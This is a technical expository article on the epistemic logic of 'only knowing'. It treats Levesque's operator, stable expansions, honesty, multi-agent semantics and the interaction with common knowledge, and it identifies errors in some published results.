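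Levesque's logic therefore drops one of Cramer and colleagues' requirements, that O_A φ be satisfiable for every φ. The requirement fails only for formulas about A's own knowledge, and this seems right, because K_A p provides no fact from which an agent could have learned p.

The formula b → K_A b, from Moore's example about the older brother, has one solution. If A knows b, the formula is true whether or not b is, so A does not know b, which is a contradiction. If A does not know b, the formula reduces to ¬b, so A knows that it has no older brother. Negative introspection was supposed to support this conclusion, which an agent with only positive introspection could not reach.

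Since W, the set of worlds A considers possible, may be empty, the logic allows some odd solutions. ¬K_A p is all that A knows if A considers every world possible, as one would expect, but also if A considers none possible. In the second case A trivially knows p, so ¬K_A p is false everywhere, and the set of worlds where it is true is empty, just as W is. Requiring W to be nonempty, as in KD45, removes this solution.

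### Birds that typically fly

The formula with exactly one solution, ¬K_A ¬p → p, can express a default rule. Let f stand for "Tweety flies". Then ¬K_A ¬f → f means that Tweety flies unless A knows that it doesn't. If this is all A knows, A concludes that Tweety flies. The following derivation adapts one by Halpern and Lakemeyer.

1. O_A (¬K_A ¬f → f). Assumption.
2. K_A (¬K_A ¬f → f). From line 1 by the definition of O_A.
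3. N_A (¬K_A ¬f ∧ ¬f). From line 1, because this is the negation of the rule.
4. N_A ¬f. From line 3.
5. ¬K_A ¬f. From line 4 by A5, because f is consistent.
6. K_A ¬K_A ¬f. From line 5 by A4.
7. K_A f. From lines 2 and 6 by A2.

A5 establishes A's ignorance at line 5, and negative introspection lets A reason from that ignorance at line 6. Without A5, we could not rule out an agent who accepts the rule and also knows that Tweety does not fly.

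Let t stand for the fact that Tweety is a bird, and let φ be t ∧ (t ∧ ¬K_A ¬f → f). The calculation by cases again leaves one solution, the set of worlds where t and f are both true. If A then learns that Tweety is a penguin and cannot fly, the formula becomes φ ∧ ¬f. The only solution is now the set of worlds where t is true and f is false, and A no longer believes that Tweety flies. As in the card example, the entailments are ordinary, and the conclusion changes because the second formula describes a different agent.

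Two defaults can conflict, as when Tweety comes from Antarctica and A also has the rule that animals from there do not fly unless A knows otherwise, ¬K_A f → ¬f. If A knows f, the rules reduce to f. If A knows ¬f, they reduce to ¬f. If A knows neither, they reduce to f ∧ ¬f, which leaves W empty, so A would know both, contradicting the assumption. There are therefore two solutions, and someone who is told exactly what A's rules are can conclude that A knows f or A knows ¬f, but not which.

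The rule is stronger than the English phrase "birds typically fly", which can be true even if A fails to notice one flightless bird. The rule is false at any world where Tweety is flightless and A does not know it, so an agent who relies on it can be wrong, as K45 permits.

### Stable sets and stable expansions

Moore had described the beliefs of such an agent as a set of sentences, without an operator for only knowing. The starting point was Robert Stalnaker's notion of a stable set. *Possible World Partition Sequences* (2013) defines a set T as stable if it meets three conditions:

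- T contains every logical consequence of its members.
- If T contains ψ, it also contains K_A ψ.
- If T does not contain ψ, it contains ¬K_A ψ.

The second and third conditions are positive and negative introspection, stated for a set of beliefs. Halpern and Lakemeyer note that the stable sets are exactly the sets of everything that A knows in some situation.

Stability alone does not limit A's beliefs to those its premises support. Konolige (1992) describes an agent whose only premise is p ∨ q. One stable set that contains this premise also contains p and K_A p. An agent with these beliefs is perfectly introspective but has no reason to believe p. Moore excluded such sets by requiring every belief to follow from the premises together with A's own knowledge and ignorance, which gives the stable expansion defined in the previous section. The set containing p is not a stable expansion of p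 ∨ q, because K_A p is consistent with p being false and so does not help to derive p.

*Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* (2011) calls the idea behind only knowing the "All I Know Assumption". Without it, a theory would only list propositions that the agent believes, and the agent might know much more. The sets of worlds that satisfy the assumption are the fixed points that correspond to Moore's expansions.

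By Levesque's theorem, O_A φ is true in a maximal state W if and only if the set of everything A believes in W is a stable expansion of φ. (Here φ and the beliefs may contain K_A but not N_A.) This follows from the method of cases used in the table above. In a given state W, each formula K_A ψ is either true at every world or false at every world. If we replace each such part of φ with ⊤ or ⊥ accordingly, we get an objective formula φ* that agrees with φ at all worlds when A's state is W. A's beliefs are a stable expansion of φ exactly when its objective beliefs are the consequences of φ*. O_A φ is true exactly when W is the set of φ*-worlds. These two conditions are equivalent when W is maximal.

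The table therefore also counts stable expansions, with two for K_A p → p, one for ¬K_A ¬p → p and none for the other formulas. Lakemeyer explains in lecture slides from 2013 that when φ has several expansions, O_A φ entails that A believes ψ only if every expansion contains ψ.

The expansion in which A believes p because of K_A p → p has troubled many writers, because the belief supports itself. This expansion depends on negative introspection. According to *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010), Moore's logic coincides with the nonmonotonic version of KD45. In that version, A's beliefs are whatever KD45 proves from the premises and from A's ignorance, without adding K_A ψ as a premise for each belief ψ. If A believes p, A does not believe ¬K_A p, so ¬K_A ¬K_A p is one of the premises about A's ignorance. Negative introspection in its contraposed form, ¬K_A ¬K_A p → K_A p, then gives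 K_A p, and the rule K_A p → p yields p. Later writers have defined stricter kinds of expansion that exclude self-supporting beliefs.

### Measuring least knowledge

Another way to define only knowing φ is to choose the state in which A knows φ and as little else as possible. We cannot find this state by checking which stable sets contain others, because no consistent stable set properly contains another stable set.

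1. S contains ¬K_A ψ, because S does not contain ψ.
2. T contains ¬K_A ψ, because T contains everything in S.
3. T contains K_A ψ, because T contains ψ.

So T is inconsistent, which contradicts our assumption. When Ava turns over the second card and learns q, she stops knowing ¬K_A q. Every gain in knowledge involves a loss of this kind. The only stable set that properly contains another is the inconsistent set of all formulas.

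We can still compare what agents know about the outside world. A stable set's objective formulas, which *Possible World Partition Sequences* calls its kernel, determine the rest of the set. When Ava learns q, her kernel grows, since she loses only a formula about her own knowledge. The agent who knows least is then the one with the smallest kernel, who also considers the most worlds possible.

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proposed an account of only knowing in 1984. It takes every state in which A knows φ, each of which is a set of worlds, and forms their union. If A still knows φ in the union, φ is honest, and the union is the state of an agent who knows only φ. If not, φ is dishonest, and no agent could truthfully claim to know only φ.

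Their example of a dishonest formula is K_A p ∨ K_A q. A knows this formula if every world it considers possible is a p-world, or if every one is a q-world. The union of all such sets contains every world where p or q is true, and an agent who considers all of those worlds possible knows neither p nor q. An agent who knows only p, or only q, satisfies the formula but knows more than it. Neither of these agents knows less than the other, and no agent who satisfies the formula knows less than both.

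For objective ψ, an agent in Halpern and Moses's minimal state knows ψ exactly when K_A φ entails K_A ψ. This is the revised principle considered earlier, which contradicted negative introspection when applied to every formula. Halpern and Moses apply it only to objective formulas, as A5 does, and introspection determines what else the agent knows.

*Honesty in partial logic* (1996) describes honesty, roughly, as the existence of a minimal stable expansion, and locates the difficulty in choosing the ordering that defines "minimal". "Stable expansion" here must mean any stable set that contains φ. Moore's stricter definition leads to different results, as a comparison of Levesque's operator with Halpern and Moses's account shows:

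| φ | States where O_A φ is true (Levesque) | Least knowledge (Halpern and Moses) |
|---|---|---|
| p | p-worlds | p-worlds |
| K_A p → p | all worlds, or p-worlds | all worlds |
| K_A p | none | p-worlds |
| ¬K_A p → p | none | p-worlds |
| ¬K_A ¬p → p | p-worlds | dishonest |
| p → K_A p | ¬p-worlds | dishonest |
| K_A p ∨ K_A q | none | dishonest |

The accounts agree on objective formulas. For K_A p → p, Halpern and Moses's account has no self-supporting solution, because the state where A knows nothing is larger. Their account also accepts K_A p, because it treats knowing that one knows p as equivalent to knowing p. Levesque's clause also checks the worlds outside W. K_A p is true there too, so that formula does not explain why A excluded them.

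But Halpern and Moses's account cannot represent default rules. A consistent introspective agent that knows ¬K_A ¬p → p must know p or know ¬p, so K_A (¬K_A ¬p → p) is equivalent to K_A p ∨ K_A ¬p. The rule is therefore dishonest for the same reason as K_A p ∨ K_A q, and so is Moore's premise about his brother, p → K_A p. Levesque's operator picks out a single state in both cases because it distinguishes between the alternatives. With the rule ¬K_A ¬p → p, for example, an agent who knows p can derive p from the rule and its own ignorance of ¬p, whereas an agent who knows ¬p has a belief that the rule does not support.

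*Reasoning About Only Knowing with Many Agents* (Halpern 1993) shows that for one agent the account of least knowledge stays the same if we replace S5 with K45 or KD45. Many had assumed that the choice mattered, since Halpern and Moses worked in S5 and Levesque in K45. Whether A knows φ depends only on the worlds in W, so it doesn't matter if the real world lies outside W, and adding the empty set to a union doesn't change it.

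### Adding "for all" and "there is"

Levesque's logic also covers first-order formulas, which can refer to individuals and generalise about them. It has infinitely many standard names, one for each individual, and a world specifies which atomic statements about the named individuals are true. "For all x" means "for every name", and the clauses for K_A, N_A and O_A stay the same.

The operator can then distinguish knowing that someone has a property from knowing who has it. In Lakemeyer's example, all an agent knows is that George's father is a teacher. The agent knows that someone is a teacher, but there is no one it knows to be a teacher, since it does not know who George's father is. Only the first conclusion would follow from K_A alone, because an agent who knows that George's father is a teacher may also know who he is.

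With quantifiers, A's objective beliefs no longer determine everything it believes. *Embedding Non-Ground Logic Programs into Autoepistemic Logic for Knowledge Base Combination* (2008) points out that two stable expansions can share the same objective part in first-order autoepistemic logic. Suppose a lottery has infinitely many tickets and the language has no word for "odd". In one state, Ava considers possible every world where all the odd-numbered tickets win. In another, she has also ruled out the world where no other ticket wins. An objective sentence names only finitely many tickets, so it cannot distinguish "exactly the odd tickets win" from "the odd tickets and one unnamed even ticket win". Ava therefore has the same objective beliefs in both states, but she knows only in the second that some ticket wins besides those she knows to be winners.

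A5 applies only if ¬α is consistent. Since first-order logic is undecidable, there is no general method for checking whether a line in a proof uses A5 correctly, as Levesque's 1990 paper acknowledged. Lakemeyer and Halpern, in *Levesque's axiomatization of only knowing is incomplete*, found that some first-order formulas are true in every situation but do not follow from the axioms, even if we take every correct instance of A5 as given.

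## What changes when there are several agents?

In Levesque's logic, an agent's epistemic state is a set of truth assignments. This is enough for one agent, because apart from its own knowledge, it has only atomic facts to be ignorant of. But suppose Ava has seen that a card is red and wonders whether Ben has seen it too. She considers two worlds possible, one where he has and one where he hasn't. Both have the same truth assignment, so no set of truth assignments can represent her uncertainty.

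A world therefore also has to specify what Ben knows, including what he knows about Ava and possibly whether some formula is all he knows. Facts of this last kind cause most of the problems discussed below.

### Facts from A's point of view

For Ava, Ben's knowledge is part of the outside world, just as the colour of a card is. A-objective formulas therefore combine atomic facts with formulas that begin with another agent's operator, whatever follows that operator. For example, K_B K_A p mentions Ava's knowledge, but it describes what Ben knows about her, and she can't discover that by introspection.

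A-subjective formulas are combinations of formulas that begin with K_A or N_A. Halpern and Lakemeyer show that every formula is equivalent to one in which K_A and N_A apply only to A-objective formulas. So A's state depends only on which A-objective possibilities A has ruled out, and complete descriptions of the A-objective facts can replace Levesque's truth assignments.

### Holding A's state fixed

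Humberstone, and later Ben-David and Gafni, gave N_A the obvious clause for Kripke structures, under which N_A φ is true at w if φ is true at every world that A does not consider possible at w. Cramer and colleagues' clause for M_A is equivalent, since M_A φ = N_A ¬φ.

This clause lets A's state vary between worlds. If Ava does not know p at w, she may still know p at some world v that she rules out. Then ¬K_A p is false at v, so N_A ¬K_A p is false at w. But Levesque's axiom A4 requires N_A ¬K_A p to be true at w, because ¬K_A p is true there.

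Halpern and Lakemeyer first try a direct repair, checking only the excluded worlds where A has the same accessible worlds as at w. This keeps A's state fixed, but the structure may have too few worlds. For example, in a structure with a single world, accessible from itself, where p is true, A excludes nothing. N_A p is therefore trivially true, and K_A p is true as well. This combination violates axiom A5 because p could have been false, even though the structure has no world where it is.

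So the structure must have a world for each combination of a state for A and a complete set of A-objective facts. It can exist only if the logic allows all these combinations.

### Why K45 allows every combination

In K45, any consistent set of A-objective formulas is consistent with any consistent set of A-subjective ones. Halpern and Lakemeyer prove this first for basic formulas, meaning those without N or O. The easiest way to see this result is to join two structures.

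1. Take a world u in one structure where the A-objective formulas are true.
2. Take a world v in another structure where the A-subjective formulas are true.
3. Add a new world x with the same atomic facts as u.
4. At x, let B consider possible the worlds that B considers possible at u.
5. At x, let A consider possible the worlds that A considers possible at v.
6. Let no agent consider x possible at any world.

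The relations remain transitive and Euclidean. A-objective formulas have the same truth values at x as at u, because they depend only on the atomic facts and what B considers possible. A-subjective formulas have the same truth values at x as at v.

For example, Ava may be certain that the card is red (K_A p) when it is black (¬p), while Ben is certain that she is not certain it is red (K_B ¬K_A p). Both are wrong, which K45 permits. If knowledge had to be true, x would have to be accessible from itself, and the construction would fail.

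Because of this freedom, only knowing does not conflict with the K45 axioms when there are many agents. Whatever state Ava is in, she learns nothing about Ben by introspection, so she can consider or exclude any A-objective possibility. If she only knows p, she considers possible every A-objective description in which p is true. Some of these include K_B p and others ¬K_B p, so she does not know whether Ben knows p.

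### The canonical model

Lakemeyer's 1993 semantics uses one very large structure, the canonical model of K45. Its worlds are the maximal consistent sets of basic formulas, which are consistent sets that would become inconsistent if any other basic formula were added. Each set completely describes a world in basic terms. Agent A considers v possible at w if v contains every φ for which w contains K_A φ.

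An A-set is a maximal consistent set of basic A-objective formulas. By the result on combinations, for any world w and any A-set there is exactly one world where that A-set is true and A's state is the same as at w. So when we evaluate N_A with A's state held fixed, the possible and excluded worlds together cover all the A-sets, just as they cover all the truth assignments in Levesque's logic.

But not every set of A-sets can be A's state. In the canonical model, O_A ¬O_B p is false at every world, so Ava can never know only that p is not all Ben knows. This is odd, because Ben could truthfully tell her that p is not all he knows.

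To see why it fails, suppose O_A ¬O_B p were true. Then Ava would have to exclude every A-set in which Ben only knows p. Let Γ be one such set.

1. Take any finite part Δ of Γ. Its formulas nest knowledge operators only to some finite depth.
2. There is a more deeply nested formula, of the form K_B K_A K_B K_A ... p, that Δ leaves open.
3. So some A-set contains Δ and also says that Ben knows this deeper formula. Ben then knows more than p, so Ava must consider this A-set possible.
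4. Every finite part of Γ therefore belongs to an A-set that Ava considers possible.
5. In the canonical model, Ava can exclude Γ only by knowing some basic A-objective formula that is false there. The negation of that formula is a finite part of Γ, so by line 4 it is true at a world she considers possible, and she does not know the formula after all.
6. She therefore considers Γ possible, along with a world where O_B p is true.

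Halpern and Lakemeyer call an A-set a limit of a collection of A-sets if every finite part of it is contained in some member of the collection, as in line 4. A collection is limit closed if it contains all its limits. Every state in the canonical model is limit closed, but the collection of A-sets where "Ben only knows p" is false is not. Similarly, no statement about finitely many decimal digits can exclude one third without also excluding other numbers.

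The axioms for this semantics are Levesque's with an operator for each agent, except that A5 applies to basic A-objective formulas α whose negation is consistent in K45. They are complete for formulas in which no agent's N appears inside another agent's operator. This language includes O_A K_B p but not O_A O_B p or O_A ¬O_B p. All the semantics that Halpern and Lakemeyer consider agree on this language.

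### The A-set approach

Halpern's semantics, also from 1993, evaluates N_A φ across all K45 structures rather than within a single one. N_A φ is true at w if φ is true at every world, in any K45 structure, where A considers the same A-sets possible as at w but the actual A-set is not one of them. Since any collection of A-sets can now be A's state, limit closure no longer applies, and O_A ¬O_B p is satisfiable.

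The trouble is that K_A ¬O_B p ∧ N_A ¬O_B p is also satisfiable. This formula means that "Ben only knows p" is false at every world Ava considers possible and at every world she excludes. But it is possible for Ben to only know p, so these two sets of worlds seem to leave out a world where he does.

The worlds are missing because A-sets contain only basic formulas, and basic formulas do not determine whether O_B p is true. Halpern and Lakemeyer start from a situation where Ben only knows p and remove one of the B-sets that he considers possible. Because basic formulas are finite, this removal does not change the truth value of any of them, but it makes O_B p false. So each A-set that describes a world where Ben only knows p also describes one where he does not.

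Now suppose Ava considers one world possible for each A-set, and O_B p is false in all of these worlds. Then K_A ¬O_B p is true. She has excluded no A-set, so N_A φ is trivially true for every φ, including ¬O_B p.

The same state also makes O_A ¬O_B p true, but for the wrong reason. N_A ⊥ is true there, so O_A ⊤ is true too. O_A ⊤ is supposed to mean that Ava knows only what is true everywhere, yet she knows that O_B p is false.

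### Adding validity to the language

Both problems come from describing the world to Ava in basic formulas. A full generalisation of A5 would apply to every A-objective α whose negation is consistent, including formulas that contain N and O. But this would make the axiom circular, since "consistent" would have to mean consistent in the logic that the axiom helps to define.

Halpern and Lakemeyer avoid the circularity by adding an operator to the language. Val φ means that φ is valid, and Sat φ, short for ¬Val ¬φ, means that φ is satisfiable. The central axiom becomes:

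Sat(¬α) → (N_A α → ¬K_A α), for every A-objective α.

Further axioms determine which formulas are satisfiable. Under one, if an A-objective formula and an A-subjective formula are each satisfiable, so is their conjunction. This extends the earlier result about combinations to formulas that are not basic. Under the simplest form of another, if α and γ are A-objective and α ∨ γ is valid, then K_A α ∧ N_A γ is satisfiable.

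These axioms settle both of the disputed formulas.

1. Val(p ∨ ¬p), since this is a tautology.
2. Sat(K_B p ∧ N_B ¬p), from line 1. This is Sat(O_B p).
3. N_A ¬O_B p → ¬K_A ¬O_B p, from line 2 by the central axiom.
4. Val(¬O_B p ∨ O_B p), since this is a tautology.
5. Sat(K_A ¬O_B p ∧ N_A O_B p), from line 4. This is Sat(O_A ¬O_B p).

Line 3 rules out the unwanted combination, and line 5 allows Ava to know only that Ben does not only know p.

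The matching semantics is the extended canonical model. Its worlds are the maximal consistent sets of the new logic, so they contain formulas with N, O and Val. States are still limit closed, but this no longer causes a problem, because O_B p is now one of the formulas that describe a world, so a world where it is true cannot be the limit of worlds where it is false. N_A has its own accessibility relation, and the worlds for K_A and N_A may overlap, as in the looser version of Levesque's semantics.

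The axioms are sound and complete for this model. They prove either Val φ or ¬Val φ for each formula φ of the original language, so one can replace Val φ with ⊤ or ⊥. Deciding whether a formula is provable is PSPACE-complete, as it is for K45 with several agents. The algorithm separates a formula into atomic facts and one part for each agent, then uses the axioms for Sat to reduce each part to shorter formulas. It handles the alternatives one at a time, reusing the same memory.

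The weakness of this approach is that it builds the worlds from the axioms, so the semantics gives no independent reason to accept them. Halpern and Lakemeyer wanted a more natural semantics for the same axioms, and they admit that intuitions about nested N operators of different agents are "not well grounded".

### Reasoning about another agent's defaults

With several agents, reasoning from ignorance can also concern what the others know. Suppose Ava has a secret s and assumes that Ben doesn't know it unless she knows that he does. If this rule is all she knows, she concludes that he does not know the secret:

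O_A (¬K_A K_B s → ¬K_B s) → K_A ¬K_B s.

The derivation is the same as for Tweety, with ¬K_B s in place of "Tweety flies". A5 applies because ¬K_B s is A-objective and consistent. If Ava learns that Ben has found out, she only knows the conjunction of the rule and K_B s, so K_A K_B s follows.

Ben can also work out what Ava concludes from such reasoning. It is provable that an agent who only knows the Tweety rule believes that Tweety flies, so Ben knows this. If he also knows that the rule is all Ava knows, he knows that she believes Tweety flies. Neither example needs the validity operator, but it becomes necessary if Ava's rule is about what Ben only knows, such as "unless I know that p is all Ben knows, p isn't all he knows".

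Halpern and Lakemeyer doubt that one agent can often know everything another agent knows. They think it more realistic for Ben to know everything Ava knows about a particular subject, such as Tweety. Lakemeyer developed an operator for this, "only knowing about", within the canonical-model approach.

Levesque's theorem about stable expansions also carries over. The definition of an A-stable expansion is Moore's, except that the set must contain all consequences in the extended canonical model, where Moore used propositional logic. If Ava believes that Ben does not know p, she should also believe N_B ¬K_B p, which propositional logic alone would not give her. By Halpern and Lakemeyer's theorem, O_A φ is true at w if and only if two conditions hold:

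- The set of everything A believes at w is an A-stable expansion of φ.
- No world is accessible from w both for K_A and for N_A.

The second condition is new. It is needed because the two groups of worlds can overlap in the extended canonical model, which O_A φ does not allow.

### Structures of finite depth

Two later approaches look for a semantics that does not use sets of formulas as worlds. Waaler and Solhaug (2005) avoid the circularity in A5 by first using a separate proof system to define consistency for formulas of lower depth. They then interpret the logic in Kripke structures that satisfy certain constraints. According to *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited*, the constraints are quite involved, and Waaler and Solhaug concede that their models are "complex and hard to penetrate".

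Belle and Lakemeyer return to truth assignments and add only as much structure as a formula needs. With two agents, the definition goes level by level:

- A state of depth 1 for Ava is a set of truth assignments.
- A state of depth 2 for Ava is a set of pairs (w, e), where w is a truth assignment and e is a depth-1 state for Ben.
- A state of depth k for Ava is a set of pairs (w, e), where e is a state of depth k − 1 for Ben.

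If p is the only atom, Ben has four depth-1 states: {p}, {¬p}, {p, ¬p} and the empty set. Pairing each state with a truth value for p gives eight pairs, and any set of these pairs can be Ava's depth-2 state. If she knows that the card is red (p) but not whether Ben has looked, her state is {(p, {p}), (p, {p, ¬p})}.

The clause for O_A follows Levesque's. Let e_A be Ava's state, of depth k. O_A φ is true if, for every truth assignment w′ and every state e′ of depth k − 1 for Ben, the pair (w′, e′) is in e_A exactly when φ is true given e_A, e′ and w′. Ava's state stays the same while the facts and Ben's state vary, so both introspection axioms are valid, and the possible and excluded pairs together always include every pair.

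Ava only knows p when she considers possible exactly the four pairs where p is true. Ben only knows p in the two pairs where his state is {p}, so Ava only knows ¬O_B p when she considers possible exactly the other six. She cannot satisfy K_A ¬O_B p ∧ N_A ¬O_B p, because the first conjunct requires those two pairs to be outside her state and the second requires them to be inside it.

| Semantics | Is O_A ¬O_B p satisfiable? | Is K_A ¬O_B p ∧ N_A ¬O_B p satisfiable? |
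|---|---|---|
| Canonical model | no | no |
| A-set approach | yes | yes |
| Extended canonical model | yes | no |
| Finite-depth structures | yes | no |

Belle and Lakemeyer prove that their logic and the extended canonical model have the same valid formulas. They also replace the validity operator with a sequence of axioms. The first is A5 for basic A-objective formulas, with consistency judged in K45. Each later axiom extends A5 to formulas with one more alternation of N operators between agents, with consistency judged using only the earlier axioms. An anonymous referee of Halpern and Lakemeyer's paper had suggested this sequence, and Belle and Lakemeyer prove it complete for their semantics. Their logic includes quantifiers, which the earlier proposals lacked.

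One of their supporting results is wrong, though. They state that cutting a state down to the depth a formula needs preserves the formula's truth value. This is true for K but not for N or O. Suppose Ava considers possible all eight pairs except (p, {p}). O_A ⊤ is false, because she has excluded a pair. If we discard Ben's states, both truth values of p remain, so her depth-1 state excludes nothing and O_A ⊤ is true. With infinitely many atoms, which Belle and Lakemeyer assume for their axioms, an unused atom can substitute for an extra level, so the valid formulas are still the same at every sufficient depth.

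A structure of finite depth interprets only formulas up to a certain depth. This is enough for an ordinary knowledge base, which is a finite list of sentences, but not for an infinite knowledge base whose sentences have no bound on their depth, or for common knowledge, which involves every depth at once.

### Only knowing up to a depth

The example of the missing pair shows that whether an agent has excluded anything can depend on how finely we describe the worlds. In *Multi-Agent Only Knowing on Planet Kripke*, Aucher and Belle make the only-knowing operator depend on this level of detail. They return to ordinary Kripke structures and use Lawrence Moss's formulas, which describe a world completely up to a given nesting depth. With finitely many atoms, there are only finitely many such descriptions of each depth.

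Their operator O_A^k φ means that A only knows φ up to degree k. Let n be k plus the nesting depth of φ. Then O_A^k φ is true if every world A considers possible fits some depth-n description compatible with φ, and every such description fits some world A considers possible. If p is the only atom, O_A^0 p requires that Ava consider at least one world possible and that p be true at every world she considers possible. O_A^1 p also depends on what the agents know about p at those worlds. Leaving common knowledge aside, there are four possibilities for what Ava knows about p and four for what Ben knows, so Ava must consider at least sixteen worlds possible. Only knowing to a higher degree implies only knowing to a lower one, but not the reverse.

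This approach has several advantages. A finite structure can satisfy the operator, whereas in Halpern and Lakemeyer's semantics an agent who only knows p considers uncountably many worlds possible. Validity is decidable, the operator has a version for groups, and a single structure can satisfy infinitely many formulas of unbounded depth.

But the logic lacks introspection. Aucher and Belle place no conditions on the accessibility relations, so K_A p → K_A K_A p is not valid. This formula is valid in Belle and Lakemeyer's structures, so the theorem that the two logics have the same valid formulas cannot be correct as stated. Aucher and Belle's version of the example about the secret also fails. One of the descriptions compatible with Ava's rule includes both K_A K_B s and K_B s. If the rule is all she knows, she must consider a world that fits this description possible, so she does not conclude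 that Ben doesn't know the secret.

Adding introspection would bring back the earlier contradictions. O_A^1 p requires Ava to know p and to consider possible a world where she does not know p, which violates positive introspection. This happens because the descriptions include Ava's own knowledge, and nothing keeps that knowledge the same across the worlds she considers possible.

A smaller problem is also that the descriptions use only the atoms that occur in φ, so O_A^0 p does not exclude K_A q. To derive ¬K_A q from it, one has to fix a finite list of atoms that includes q and use that list for every formula.

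### Translating knowledge bases into ordinary logic

None of these semantics is a practical method for answering questions. For one agent, Levesque's representation theorem provides one by reducing questions about what follows from a knowledge base to questions in first-order logic without knowledge operators. *A Representation Theorem for Reasoning in First-Order Multi-Agent Knowledge Bases* (Schwering and Pagnucco, 2019) extends the theorem to several agents, using Belle and Lakemeyer's logic.

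Their example is a card game in which Ava and Ben each hold one card. Write H_A(x) for "Ava holds x", H_B(x) for "Ben holds x", and R for the rule that each holds exactly one card and the cards are different. Ava holds card c, and this is all she knows:

O_A (H_A(c) ∧ R ∧ ∀x (H_B(x) → O_B (H_B(x) ∧ R))).

She doesn't know which card Ben has, but she knows that whichever it is, he knows it and only knows that and the rule. The question is whether Ava knows that Ben holds a card which he can identify and she cannot:

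K_A ∃x (H_B(x) ∧ ¬K_A H_B(x) ∧ K_B H_B(x)).

The translation works from the inside out.

1. Replace O_B (H_B(x) ∧ R) with a new predicate F(x), which stands for "that he holds x, and the rule, are all Ben knows".
2. Add the axiom that if F(x) is true, then F(z) is true exactly when z = x. This is correct because an agent can only know one formula, up to logical equivalence, and the formulas for different cards are not equivalent.
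3. Replace K_B H_B(x) in the question with F(x), since H_B(x) follows from what Ben knows exactly when x is the card in F.
4. Replace K_A H_B(x) with ⊥, since Ava's knowledge base does not imply of any particular card that Ben holds it.
5. Check whether ∃x (H_B(x) ∧ F(x)) follows from Ava's translated knowledge base. It does, because R implies that Ben holds some card x, and the knowledge base then implies F(x).

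Each step requires checking only whether one ordinary first-order formula is valid, so we can use an existing theorem prover. The prover may never reach an answer, because first-order validity is undecidable. An earlier reduction by Belle and Lakemeyer required agents to know exactly what the others know, which would rule out this card game.

The method restricts what a knowledge base may contain. The formula inside O_A must be A-objective, and only knowing such a formula determines a single state at each depth. This excludes default rules such as Ava's rule about her secret, which mentions her own knowledge. The knowledge base also may not contain K. It must list all the alternatives for what Ben might only know, and the list may be infinite. In the card game, there is one alternative for each card. Ava's knowledge base therefore can't include that Ben knows the card is red without specifying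 what else he knows. Schwering and Pagnucco leave open whether the reduction can do without these restrictions, and how common knowledge would affect it.

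## Does adding common knowledge bring the contradiction back?

Finite-depth structures work well for modeling only knowing in introspective agents as long as each formula refers to finitely many levels of knowledge, but common knowledge refers to every level.

Suppose the two generals' messengers get through ten times. Each delivery adds one level, so everyone knows that they attack at dawn (d), everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for ten levels but not eleven. If d is the only atom, the depth-10 structures for these generals are identical to those for two generals who agreed on the attack face to face, yet d is common knowledge (C d) only in the face-to-face case. Depth-11 structures would distinguish the two cases, but not after an eleventh delivery. We can always choose a deep enough structure for a formula without C, but no finite depth is enough for C d. *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing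 Revisited* accepts this limitation in exchange for a simple semantics.

### Infinite sequences of structures

Belle and Lakemeyer (2015), in *Only Knowing Meets Common Knowledge*, remove the limit by giving each agent a sequence of structures, one for every finite depth. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi used similar sequences for common knowledge in 1991, but without only knowing.

With two agents, Ava's level 1 is a set of truth assignments, as before. Her level k + 1 is a set of triples (w, a, b), where w is a truth assignment, a is a level-k structure for Ava and b is a level-k structure for Ben. The 2010 structures contained only w and b. Successive levels have to meet two conditions:

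- Levels k and k + 1 contain the same truth assignments, and every triple at level k + 1 refines something at level k.
- In every triple at Ava's level k + 1, the entry for Ava is her own level k.

The condition on Ava's own entry builds in introspection, because her knowledge is the same in everything she considers possible.

Write f for a state, which consists of the sequences of all agents, and call a pair (f, w) a situation. At (f, w), Ava considers another situation (f′, w′) possible if, for every k, her level k + 1 in f contains the triple made up of w′, her level k in f′ and Ben's level k in f′. K_A φ and C φ then have their usual meanings. The clause for only knowing is:

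O_A φ is true at (f, w) if, for every situation (f′, w′), A considers (f′, w′) possible exactly when φ is true there.

Both introspection axioms are valid for each agent. Belle and Lakemeyer also list negative introspection for C as valid, but it is not. Their agents may have false beliefs, so the earlier example of Ann and Bob, who disagree about what they commonly believe, is a counterexample.

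### Why O_A p is never true

The clause for O_A looks like Levesque's, but f′ ranges over all states, including those where Ava's knowledge is different. Suppose O_A p is true at (f, w).

1. Take a state f₁ in which Ava considers every truth assignment possible, and a state f₂ in which she considers only one possible.
2. Let w′ be a truth assignment where p is true. Then p is true at (f₁, w′) and at (f₂, w′), because the truth of p depends only on w′.
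3. By the clause for O_A, Ava considers both situations possible.
4. By the condition on her own entry, her sequence in f₁ is the same as in f, and so is her sequence in f₂.
5. But her sequences in f₁ and f₂ are different.

This is the contradiction between negative introspection and the simplest account of only knowing, since the clause applies that account to situations. It does not depend on common knowledge. O_A φ is unsatisfiable for every satisfiable φ, apart from the exceptions described earlier, which already settle everything A knows.

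Cramer, Pollaci and Bogaerts (2023), in *Mathematical Foundations for Joining Only Knowing and Common Knowledge (Extended Version)*, found the error through the formula O_A (p ∧ C p), which Belle and Lakemeyer call satisfiable. Belle and Lakemeyer's example is a state in which every agent considers exactly the p-worlds possible, every agent knows this, and so on. Cramer and colleagues compare it with a state in which the agents also commonly believe some unrelated fact q. In that second state, p ∧ C p is also true at any world where p is true, but agent A does not consider the state possible because A's own knowledge is different in it.

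Cramer and colleagues cite the wrong paper in the remark where they explain this. The formula is in Belle and Lakemeyer's conference paper, but the remark cites a journal article the two published in the same year, which Cramer and colleagues themselves say does not deal with common knowledge.

Belle and Lakemeyer's further results about O_A p become trivial. For example, they construct a state to show that the agents can commonly believe that p is not all A knows, but this is common belief in every state because O_A p is false in all of them.

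### Does the equivalence with the 2010 logic survive?

Belle and Lakemeyer state that their new logic and the 2010 logic have the same valid formulas among those without C. This cannot be right, since ¬O_A p is valid in the new logic but not in the old one. The 2010 clause for O_A keeps Ava's own state fixed while the facts and Ben's state vary. Belle and Lakemeyer only outline their proof of the equivalence, an induction over formulas, and it fails at O_A.

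Formulas without O_A are unaffected, because we can unfold any finite K45 model into sequences of this kind without changing the truth value of any formula built from K and C.

The obvious repair is to consider only states f′ in which A's sequence is the same as in f. This makes both O_A p and O_A (p ∧ C p) satisfiable, but Belle and Lakemeyer's own example still fails. In that example, Ava knows that Ben considers every p-world possible, so she knows that he doesn't know q, although this does not follow from p ∧ C p. In the correct state, she leaves open everything about Ben except that he knows p and knows that p is common knowledge.

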